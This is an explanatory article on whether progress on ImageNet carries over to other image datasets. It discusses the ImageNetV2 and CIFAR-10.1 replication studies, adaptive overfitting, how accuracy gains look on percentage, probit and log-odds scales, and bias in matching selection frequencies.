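# Does progress on ImageNet carry over to other image classification datasets?

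## ImageNet and the ways its gains can carry over

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, sorted by what they show, that computer vision researchers use to train and compare programs for image classification, the task of naming the object in a picture. Since 2012 the field has measured its progress mainly by the share of a fixed set of ImageNet photographs that a program classifies correctly. Researchers keep or drop a new network design largely based on this score, and other people then apply the surviving designs to quite different pictures, such as retinal scans or wildlife camera images. This makes sense only if networks that do better on ImageNet tend to do better elsewhere. Many studies have tested that assumption, but they do not all test the same thing, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

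### Gathering and checking the images

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the full database has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. The classes come from WordNet, which groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". In papers on image classification, though, "ImageNet" nearly always means a subset of 1,000 classes that the organisers of an annual competition fixed in 2012. This subset has 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, and none of its classes contains another. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are breeds of dog, because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones.

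The ImageNet team collected pictures for each class by entering its WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. Each query returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures, which was too few, so the team added variations. For "whippet" they also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that the training images came from several engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

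Many search results were irrelevant, so people had to filter them. The ImageNet team used over 49,000 workers from 167 countries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of candidate pictures next to the definition of one class and picked out those that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Several workers voted on each picture. Because people agree more readily about cats than about Burmese cats, the team first had at least ten workers vote on a sample from each class, then used those votes to set how much agreement the class needed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%.

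For that figure, though, the workers judged only whether a picture contained the labelled object, not what else was in it or whether another of the 1,000 class names would fit better. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the label typically reflects the search query that fetched the picture. One of their examples is a validation image labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet classes.

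ImageNet's validation set is now in effect its test set. Normally, a machine-learning project trains its program on a training set, chooses settings using a validation set, and uses a test set at the end to get an unbiased score. The ImageNet competition followed this plan and kept the test labels secret, so teams had to send their predictions to an evaluation server that accepted only a limited number of requests. The validation labels were public, and anyone could compute a validation score as often as they liked. Most papers therefore reported that score, and the practice continued after the classification contest ended in 2017. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of the 50,000 validation images for which the program's first guess matches the label.

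Researchers choose between designs using the same images on which they later report results, so scores may creep up over the years for reasons specific to those images. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it was the main reason people began to doubt ImageNet progress.

### From AlexNet to 91%

The modern record begins with AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 competition and has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%. *MAPS* (2026), which probes standard trained networks with synthetic 3D scenes, lists 76.1% for ResNet-50, a 2015 design still in wide use, and 84.1% for the much later ConvNeXt-Base. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) call EVA-02 the best-performing model on ImageNet. They measured it at 91.3% against the original labels, leaving out the few validation images that contain no ImageNet class.

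"About 91%" is a better summary of the top ImageNet accuracy than any exact record. *OmniVec2* (2025), for instance, reports 93.6% for its network in one passage and 89.3% in another. The top accuracy has also changed little in recent years. The leaderboard in OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet* lists a network called CoCa at 91.0% in May 2022.

Older accounts often quote much higher accuracies because the competition used top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among five guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winners' top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% with AlexNet and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts ImageNet among the benchmarks on which the best systems match or beat people. Nearly all the studies of whether progress carries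 over use top-1 figures, which can't be compared directly with top-5 figures.

### What might carry over

Suppose someone trains a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and it scores 76%. The question "Does it transfer?" can be about the architecture (the network's design) or the checkpoint (this particular trained network, with its learned weights).

The most direct experiment tests the checkpoint, without further training, on new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. If accuracy falls, then the 76% validation accuracy was higher than the checkpoint's accuracy on photographs of these classes in general. The experimenter can match the new photographs to the validation images as closely as possible, as in ImageNetV2, the replica test set of Recht and colleagues, or take them from a different kind of source. Researchers call a systematic difference between the two sets of images a distribution shift.

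Most people who use ImageNet networks want to sort images into their own classes, such as car models or skin lesions, and have a modest number of labelled examples. The network has no outputs for classes it wasn't trained on, so they adapt it in one of two ways. With frozen features, also called a linear probe, they keep the weights fixed and train a simple classifier on the numbers that the next-to-last layer produces for each picture. With fine-tuning, they start from the ImageNet weights and continue training the whole network on the new pictures. Both methods test whether what the network learned from ImageNet is useful for another task. Transfer can also go the other way, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet with frozen features from a network trained on other image collections.

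Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared networks on a dozen other datasets and faced an ambiguity. If a better ImageNet network also does better after fine-tuning on another dataset, the reason may be its pretrained weights or its architecture. Training the same architecture on that dataset from random starting weights separates the two. This experiment bears on the field's research habits more than on any one network, because researchers used ImageNet for a decade to decide which architectures were good. Training from scratch on unrelated images shows whether those decisions were sound for other datasets.

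ImageNet gains can carry over in one way but not in another. A design might work very well on X-rays even though the weights it learned from ImageNet are nearly useless there. A checkpoint might do poorly on unfamiliar photographs of its own classes and still classify birds well after fine-tuning, which lets it learn what is specific to the bird images. Evidence about one kind of transfer is therefore at best a hint about the others.

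*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) draws a similar distinction using the theory of psychological testing, in which an intelligence test score supports conclusions about a person only under further assumptions. The paper separates inferences from ImageNet to more data like ImageNet, to other benchmarks, and to image classification in general. Each inference needs assumptions that the previous one did not. Freiesleben and Zezulka think data can do less to settle the last one, because it depends on whether 1,000 classes with one label per picture represent the task fairly. Most of the experiments bear on the first two inferences.

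Researchers were concerned about whether classifiers work beyond their training dataset before ImageNet became dominant. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained classifiers on one popular image dataset and tested them on the others. According to Kornblith and colleagues, classifiers trained on many of the early datasets could barely generalise to images from elsewhere.

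### Accuracy, gain and order

Whichever experiment one runs, the result has more than one side. Take three networks and three new datasets, with invented accuracies in per cent:

| | ImageNet | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 70 | 58 | 88 | 71 |
| Network Y | 75 | 63.5 | 88.5 | 79 |
| Network Z | 80 | 69 | 89 | 75 |
| Slope | | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pearson's r | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
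| Spearman's rho | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

On dataset A, every network loses 11 or 12 points, but the gain from X to Z is slightly larger than on ImageNet. On dataset B, scores are high and the networks rank in the same order as on ImageNet, but a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of only one point. On dataset C, the average accuracy is 75%, the same as on ImageNet, but the best ImageNet network ranks second.

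The slope is the gain on the new dataset per point gained on ImageNet, taken from the straight line that best fits the networks when their accuracy on the new dataset is plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet. Pearson's r measures how closely the networks keep to that line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (all exactly on a rising line). It does not measure how steep the line is. A and B both have a perfect r. The slope equals r times the ratio of the spread of scores on the new dataset to the spread on ImageNet, so a paper that reports only r = 0.99 does not show whether a one-point gain on ImageNet goes with a gain of a whole point elsewhere or a tenth of one.

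Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the rankings instead of the scores, so it depends only on order. Kendall's tau, which also depends only on order, is the share of pairs that the two datasets put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For dataset C, two of the three pairs are in the same order, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Freiesleben and Zezulka frame their inferences in terms of scores and ranks, and consider the claim about ranks much safer. A claim about gain per point falls between the two, since it requires more than the same order but less than matching scores.

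Correlations also depend on which networks are included. A set that runs from AlexNet to the latest designs will show a high r on almost any dataset because the networks differ so much in accuracy. Among networks with similar accuracy, chance affects the ranking. Recht and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.9% for one of the strongest networks in their collection on the 50,000 validation images, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.5% to 83.2%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the interval can reach a full point either way, so two networks half a point apart may change places by chance.

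How large an improvement one percentage point of accuracy represents depends on the starting accuracy. Going from 80% to 81% raises a network's odds of giving a correct answer from 4:1 to about 4.26:1, a factor of about 1.07, and removes a twentieth of its mistakes. Going from 95% to 96% raises the odds from 19:1 to 24:1, a factor of about 1.26, and removes a fifth of the mistakes.

Many of the datasets to which people transfer ImageNet networks are easy, with accuracies above 90%, which leaves little room for gains in percentage points. Kornblith and colleagues therefore work with the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p. Equal distances on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, so going from 95% to 96% counts as a larger gain (0.234) than going from 80% to 81% (0.064). The scale also lets them average a network's results over easy and hard datasets without the hard ones,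 where scores vary most in raw points, dominating the average.

The probit scale is similar but uses the bell curve. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left: 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%. Recht and colleagues found that accuracies on old and new test sets fit a straight line better on this scale than as raw percentages, and they offer a simple model of how this could happen. They stress that the model is an illustration and should not be taken as the true explanation.

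In the model, every image has a difficulty τ, every network has a skill s, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on the set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). The probit of that accuracy, found by inverting Φ, is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which rises linearly with skill. So the probits of a group of networks on any two such test sets lie on a straight line. The slope of that line depends only on the spread of difficulties in each set. If the spreads are equal, the slope is exactly 1, and a harder test set lowers every network's probit by the same amount.

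If the new test set is harder by 0.4 on the probit scale for every network, networks with 60%, 80% and 90% accuracy on ImageNet score 44.2%, 67.1% and 81.1% on the new set. Each percentage point gained on ImageNet then corresponds to 1.14 points on the new set between the first two networks and 1.40 between the last two. Gains on the new set therefore appear larger among the better networks, even though the difficulty increased equally for all of them on the probit scale.

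The same thing can happen in reverse when ImageNet is the harder of the two datasets. If networks with 44.2%, 67.1% and 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet get 60%, 80% and 90% on the other dataset, the slope in percentage points is 0.87 between the first two networks and 0.71 between the last two. People use "diminishing returns" to mean either a slope below 1 or a slope that falls as ImageNet accuracy rises. Here returns diminish in both senses when measured in percentage points, but in neither sense on the probit scale, where the slope stays at 1.

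## New test sets built by ImageNet's own recipe

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Most later work on whether ImageNet gains carry over starts from this experiment. They wanted to know whether adaptive overfitting, caused by repeated tuning on the same test images, had inflated scores on the two benchmarks. A single network's lower score on new images might only mean that those images are harder, so they tested dozens of classifiers, from methods older than AlexNet to the best networks of 2018. If adaptive overfitting had occurred, it should have hurt the latest networks most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning on the old images. Each further point on the old test set would then bring a smaller gain on the new one.

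### Copying CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, published in 2009, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Paid students picked the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under about 75,000 keywords. The students used only part of the collection, so Recht and colleagues could draw new pictures from it.

They first worked out which keywords CIFAR-10 had drawn on, because the pictures within a class vary a lot. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and fire trucks are mostly red and look quite unlike dump trucks. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact duplicate in Tiny Images, so the team could look up its keyword. They kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and collected new pictures in the same proportions.

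One author then took the role of the student annotators, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each keyword and choosing new ones according to the original instruction sheet, about 9,000 in all. A second author, in the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, threw out unclear pictures. The team also removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, since a network may have memorised those.

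The finished test set, called CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. The authors kept it small because some keywords had few suitable pictures left, and taking all of them might have made the new set harder than the old one. At this size, a score of 90% is still accurate to about one point either way. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete. They reported an early version of this half of the work in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

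### Copying the ImageNet validation set

Recht and colleagues modeled their new ImageNet test set on the validation set rather than the competition's official test set. Researchers had tuned their networks on the validation set, so overfitting was most likely to show up there. Its images also came almost entirely from Flickr, which made it easier to match.

The team searched Flickr for each class's WordNet synonyms and kept pictures that people had taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, starting the day after the final competition data came out. The team avoided the original years because ImageNet might already include the good pictures from that time, and near-duplicates would have been hard to spot. The drawback is that what people photograph may have changed since then. The team sorted the search results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" and "interestingness"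 orderings may rely on networks trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such networks already recognise. Where a class had too few good pictures, the team widened the queries much as the ImageNet team had done, and extended the period to July 2014. The searches gave 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then filtered the candidate images much as in the original project. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

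Recht and colleagues couldn't copy the original filter exactly, because the ImageNet team never published how much agreement it had required for each class, and nobody could rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012. Instead, they mixed at least six original validation images into every grid, three from the class in question and three from a closely related class. They resized the new images to the most common size of the old ones and disguised all the web addresses, so that workers couldn't easily tell them apart. They could then see how often the new workers selected the old images, and choose new images that the same workers selected about as often.

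They did this class by class because selection frequencies vary widely between classes. Workers selected images of African elephants 80% to 100% of the time. In the class "nail", meaning the fastener, many workers expected fingernails, and the frequencies were much lower. For each class, the team sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency, then drew ten new images in the same proportions. In 0.8% of cases the right band had run out, so they took an image from a higher band, which if anything made the new set easier. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images.

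Finally, the authors checked every image themselves and replaced the wrong ones, repeating this 33 times until nothing more needed changing. In one round, about half of the new "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, a larger share than in the original set, so they swapped some of them for live sharks. Their review could not remove every weakness of the recipe, and Volkov and colleagues find that ImageNet's labelling problems have carried over to the test sets derived from it.

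The result is ImageNetV2, with 10,000 images. The team drew two easier versions from the same candidates by requiring more agreement among workers, but "ImageNetV2" usually means the version with matched frequencies, as it does here.

### Lower scores, same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2. The ImageNetV2 group consisted of 64 neural networks and three classifiers that used Fisher vectors, a method from before AlexNet. Every classifier did worse on the new images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, they report drops of 11 to 14 points, though the 64 neural networks in their full table of results lost between 10.3 and 13.6.

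The top-1 accuracy of PNASNet, the best network on the original validation set, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, about what VGG-16, a design from 2014, scores on the original images. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which the authors equate with roughly five years of progress. Chance can't explain these drops, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two points either way.

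The ranking, however, hardly changed. None of the 67 ImageNet classifiers moved more than five places, and none of the 34 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved more than four. Spearman's rho, computed from the published ranks, is 0.997 for ImageNet and 0.98 for CIFAR-10. Both groups of classifiers span a wide range of accuracies, which raises rho, and networks with nearly equal scores did swap places. PNASNet, for example, came third on ImageNetV2, behind two versions of NASNet that it had beaten by 0.2 and 0.4 points on the original images.

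### The fitted lines

The new scores followed the old ones closely enough for Recht and colleagues to summarise each set of results with a straight line. With accuracies in per cent, the lines are

new = 1.69 × old − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 for ImageNet.

To see how much the lines depend on the particular classifiers in the collection, the authors resampled the data 100,000 times and refitted the lines. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. The intervals for the constants are −78.6 to −67.5 for CIFAR-10 and −26.0 to −17.8 for ImageNet.

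ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, so the second line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the network actually scored 67.0%. AlexNet scored 56.5% on ImageNet, so the line gives 42.5%, and the network actually scored 44.0%.

Both slopes are above 1, so each percentage point gained on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 on ImageNetV2. The effect was much stronger on CIFAR-10, where a Shake-Shake network led a standard 110-layer ResNet by 3.6 points on the old test set (97.1% against 93.5%) and by 7.8 on the new one (93.0% against 85.2%).

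The size of each drop depends on a network's old accuracy as well as on the negative constant. On ImageNet, the line implies a drop of 20.2 − 0.11 × old accuracy, or 14.0 points for AlexNet and 11.1 for PNASNet. Better networks lost less, whereas overfitting to the old images should have made them lose more.

Across top-1 and top-5 accuracy on the three versions of the new ImageNet test set, only one slope was clearly below 1. It was 0.88, for top-5 accuracy on the easiest version. The paper does not settle whether this was a sign of overfitting, because the best networks already score about 97% on that version and may have had little room left to improve.

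### Why the points fall on a line

Under the model of image difficulty and network skill described earlier, all networks fall on one straight line on the probit scale. The derivation takes only a few steps.

In the model, a network with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). One can picture the network drawing a random number Z from the standard bell curve for each image and getting the image right whenever Z ≤ s − τ, or equivalently whenever

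Z + τ ≤ s.

The difficulties in the test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Z follows one with mean 0 and variance 1, and it is independent of τ. The sum of two independent bell-curve variables is again a bell-curve variable, and the means and variances add. So Z + τ has mean μ and variance σ² + 1, and the network's accuracy α on the whole test set is the chance that such a variable comes out below s:

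α = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Now take two test sets, the old one with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the new one with μ₂ and σ₂². Write a₁ and a₂ for the probits of the same network's two accuracies. Undoing Φ gives

a₁ = (s − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + 1) and a₂ = (s − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

The first equation can be solved for the skill, s = μ₁ + a₁√(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the second gives a₂ = u·a₁ + v, where

u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

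Neither u nor v depends on the skill s, so both are the same for every network, and all the networks lie on one line. If the new images are harder on average, v is negative. If their difficulty varies more than that of the old images, u is below 1.

The model makes strong assumptions, including that a single number captures a network's ability and that difficulties follow a bell curve. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives a nearly straight line from weaker assumptions, starting from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes. For every pair among 66 of the ImageNet classifiers, the weaker one is right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. For about three quarters of the pairs, this happens on fewer than 5% of images.

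Suppose a more accurate network always got right every image that a less accurate one did, and take three networks with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test set. On a tenth of the old images, only the weakest network is wrong. On another tenth, only the best is right. The middle network gets right everything the weakest does, plus the images that only the weakest misses. The slope between those two networks, with new accuracy plotted against old, is therefore the share of such images in the new test set divided by their share in the old one. The slope between the middle network and the best is the same ratio for the images that only the best gets right. If both shares rise from 10% to 11%, for example, both slopes are 1.1 and the three networks lie on a line.

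Seen this way, a slope above 1 means that, compared with the original test set, ImageNetV2 contains more images that separate strong networks from weak ones and fewer that every network gets right.

The two shares actually change by somewhat different factors, so the line is only approximate. Mania and Sra measured how much such shares differ between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. For perfectly nested networks with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy, differences of that size can put the middle network at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. They also constructed an example in which three networks with the same accuracies make their mistakes independently, and the middle one is 16 points off.

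Mania and Sra suggest that networks may be so alike because they share training data or because of the kinds of network people build, but leave the question open.

### The verdict depends on the scale

The table below compares the published line for ImageNet with a second line for the same results. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted the second line in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, after converting all accuracies to log odds. The figures are top-1 accuracies in per cent, and the last two columns show the ImageNetV2 accuracy that each line predicts.

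| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Line in percentage points | Line in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 21.2 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 15.4 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |

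The line fitted in percentage points is too low for AlexNet and PNASNet and too high for VGG-11 and ResNet-50, whose accuracies lie in between, as one would expect if the true relation curves upwards. It is far off for the Fisher vector classifiers, which Recht and colleagues left out of this fit. The line fitted in log odds is within two percentage points of the actual accuracy for every model in the table.

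Because the relation curves, the slope in percentage points depends on which classifiers are included. A least-squares line through the 64 neural networks in the published results has a slope of 1.11, as the paper reports. Adding the three Fisher vector classifiers lowers the slope to 0.97. Leaving out the Fisher vector classifiers, AlexNet and the two equally weak SqueezeNets raises it to 1.19. So "more than one point for every point" holds for the neural networks, especially the recent ones, but not for the whole history of the benchmark.

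Whether accuracy gains are slightly larger or slightly smaller on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet also depends on the scale. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose 26.4 percentage points on ImageNet and 28.2 on ImageNetV2, a slope of about 1.07. On the probit scale, it rose from 0.164 to 0.950 on ImageNet and from −0.151 to 0.589 on ImageNetV2, a slope of 0.740/0.786, or about 0.94.

The two results are compatible because the bell curve is tallest in the middle, so a given step on the probit scale adds more percentage points near 50% accuracy than near 80%. ImageNetV2 is harder, so the networks score closer to 50% on it, and the same improvement in skill produces a larger gain in percentage points.

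Comparing error rates gives a similar result without any transformation. PNASNet makes 61% fewer errors than AlexNet on the original images (17.1% against 43.5%) but only 50% fewer on ImageNetV2 (27.8% against 56.0%). Part of the progress therefore disappears on the new images if we measure it by the share of errors removed, but not if we measure it by how many more images the better network gets right, which gives the slope of 1.07. Both slopes are close to 1, though, and sampling error in the two ImageNetV2 scores alone could move either one by about 0.05.

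In their appendix, Recht and colleagues plot all 67 classifiers on both the percentage-point and probit scales, and note that the probit line describes them well over a range of 60 percentage points, from the weakest Fisher vector classifier to PNASNet. They do not report the slope of that line, and they base their statement that returns do not diminish on the fits in percentage points.

A probit line drawn through only AlexNet and PNASNet also passes close to classifiers far outside their accuracy range. It gives 14.5% for the smallest Fisher vector classifier, which scored 15.0%. Andreassen and colleagues report a fitted log-odds slope of 0.92 for ImageNet and 0.83 for CIFAR-10, where they added some weak classifiers.

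On CIFAR-10 the change of scale makes a bigger difference. The weakest of the 34 original classifiers went from 83.3% on the old test set to 67.9% on the new one, and the best went from 98.4% to 95.5%. Between these two, the slope is 1.83 in percentage points, 1.04 on the probit scale and 0.92 in log odds. Nearly all of the steepness in percentage points arises because the old test set had become so easy that scores bunched together just below 100%. The probit and log-odds slopes fall on opposite sides of 1 because the two scales stretch accuracies close to 100% differently.

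Mania and Sra found that a line fits 66 of the ImageNet classifiers better on the stretched probit scale than in percentage points. In percentage points, the line accounts for 98.8% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy (R², the square of Pearson's r), and its largest error is 4.4 points. On the probit scale, the figures are 99.8% and 1.0 point.

This does not confirm the difficulty model, because Mania and Sra also accounted for 99.7% with two straight line segments in percentage points, joined at the sixth-weakest classifier. The data clearly show a bend, but they do not show that it has exactly the shape the bell curve would give it.

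The bend also changes the slope to expect if nobody had overfitted. In percentage points, that slope would be above 1, because an equal probit shift for every network gives a steeper line, as in the earlier example. If ImageNetV2 were harder than ImageNet by the same probit amount for every network, and that amount were chosen to match AlexNet's actual 44.0%, PNASNet would score 73.7% and the slope between the two would be 1.13. PNASNet actually scored 72.2%.

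The missing 1.5 points could come from a wider spread of difficulties in the new set, from mild overfitting, or partly from chance, since PNASNet's score on ImageNetV2 is only accurate to about 0.9 points. That shortfall is small next to the 28-point gain. The slope of 1.11 rules out the possibility that the networks of the 2010s had learned little except the quirks of 50,000 pictures, but it can't rule out a loss of this size.

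### Later networks on ImageNetV2

Later studies repeated the experiment with different data and newer networks. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested many CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 and on a second, separately made replica, CIFAR-10.2. On each replica, a straight line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the new one explained more than 99% of the variation, for neural networks and older methods alike. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found that self-supervised networks lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, the same drops that Recht and colleagues had found. These networks learn from unlabelled images before a simple classifier learns the classes.

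Larger and newer collections of networks include smaller drops. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 pretrained networks on ImageNetV2, and every one scored lower than on the validation set, by roughly 6 to 14 points. The smallest drop the 2019 line can give is 9.2 points, for a network with 100% on ImageNet and 90.8% on ImageNetV2. The log-odds line gives smaller drops at high accuracy, but the drop is still 7.7 points at 90% on ImageNet. Some recent networks therefore do better on ImageNetV2 than either line predicts.

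The most recent rerun points the same way. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) ran 103 networks on ImageNetV2 and reports average accuracy for 36 of them, 79% on the validation set and 72% on ImageNetV2. Both lines would put a network with 79% on ImageNet at about 67.5% on ImageNetV2, so these networks are on average four or five points above them. That is a large gap, since the lines had fitted the networks of 2018 to within a point or two. Adaptive overfitting would have put the networks below the lines instead, even though researchers had by then spent several more years tuning on the same validation images.

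Training on other data is one possible reason. Nearly all the networks in the 2019 experiment used only the ImageNet training set, whereas many newer ones first train on far larger collections. When Mania and Sra revised their paper in early 2021, they knew of only one network, CLIP, that did clearly better on ImageNetV2 than the old trend line predicted. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

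But more data did not always help. Andreassen and colleagues took networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and tracked their ImageNetV2 accuracy during fine-tuning on ImageNet. Partway through, the networks were well above the line. As fine-tuning continued, their accuracy rose on both test sets, but their advantage over the line shrank and had disappeared by the end.

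## Why accuracy fell on the new test sets

Neural networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2. To find out why, Recht and colleagues divide the loss into three parts. The division uses two accuracies that nobody can measure directly. Imagine that the original recipe for the validation set could supply an endless stream of images, and that the 2019 recipe could supply another. Call a network's accuracy on these two streams P₁ and P₂, and its accuracy on the two actual test sets A₁ and A₂. Then

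A₁ − A₂ = (A₁ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + (P₂ − A₂).

The equation always holds because P₁ and P₂ cancel out. A₁ − P₁ is the amount adaptive overfitting adds to the published score. P₁ − P₂ is the distribution gap, which arises when one collection process yields harder images than the other. P₂ − A₂ is the random error from which 10,000 images ended up in the new set.

Random variation in which images were chosen is too small to explain the drop in accuracy, since it could hardly change a score on 10,000 images by more than two percentage points. If the 2019 selection method tended to pick harder images, that effect would count towards the distribution gap rather than chance.

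Comparing many networks separates the other two parts. If researchers had overfit to the original test set, A₁ − P₁ should have grown over the years, yet later networks lost fewer points than earlier ones. Overfitting was more likely on CIFAR-10, because its small images let far more researchers tune on it, but the later networks' advantage was even larger there. Retuning the networks' settings, training on part of the new test set and cross-validation could not account for the size of the drop.

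Recht and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. Tuning on the validation set could have inflated every network's score by the same amount, say four points. Every network would then lose those four points on new images, so the later networks would still be ahead and the slope would not change. This could happen if all the networks shared the overfitted choices, such as a common training schedule. Ruling it out would require a test set from the original collection that had been kept unused for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none for either benchmark.

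### Three test sets from one pool

The 2019 paper's best evidence for a distribution gap comes from the two easier versions of ImageNetV2, which differ from the matched version only in how they use the workers' votes. One takes ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers selected, and the other takes the ten that the largest share of workers selected.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
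|---|---|---|---|
| Matched frequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Top ten per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The changes are averages over all the classifiers, relative to the original validation set. Top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and last rows, as much as it does between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the collection, excluding AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets. Using a different rule to choose images from the same votes can therefore affect accuracy as much as several years of research on architectures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause of the drop, and suspected that the gap came from small differences in how people had judged the images.

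In the same voting, the original validation images had an average frequency of 0.71, lower than that of any new version. The networks still scored 3.2 points higher on them than on new images with an average of 0.85, which is surprising if a low frequency marks a hard image. Either the old scores were inflated after all, or the frequencies of the old and new images were not comparable.

### A bias in the matching

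*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the selection frequencies of the ImageNet validation images and the Flickr candidates were not comparable. Recht and colleagues estimated each image's frequency from about ten workers, so the estimate depended partly on chance, and a doubtful image shown to generous workers could score as high as a good one. This happened more often among the Flickr candidates because they were unfiltered search results and included many more doubtful images than the validation set, which had passed ImageNet's own filter years earlier.

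A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. In it, every image is either clear or doubtful. Each worker selects a clear image with probability 0.9 and a doubtful one with probability 0.6. The old test set is 80% clear, the Flickr pool is 40% clear, and ten workers vote on every image.

Take the images that exactly eight of the ten workers selected. A clear image gets eight votes with probability 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.194, and a doubtful one with probability 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² = 0.121. In the old test set, the share of clear images among those with eight votes is

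0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 86%.

In the Flickr pool, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.6 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 52%. So replacing an old eight-vote image with a new one will often swap a clear picture for a doubtful one. The table below repeats the calculation for every number of votes, and also assumes a network that correctly classifies 85% of clear images and 40% of doubtful ones.

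| | Clear images | Frequency in the ten votes | Frequency with fresh workers | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 80% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 76% |
| Flickr pool | 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 58% |
| Matched new set | 66% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 69.5% |

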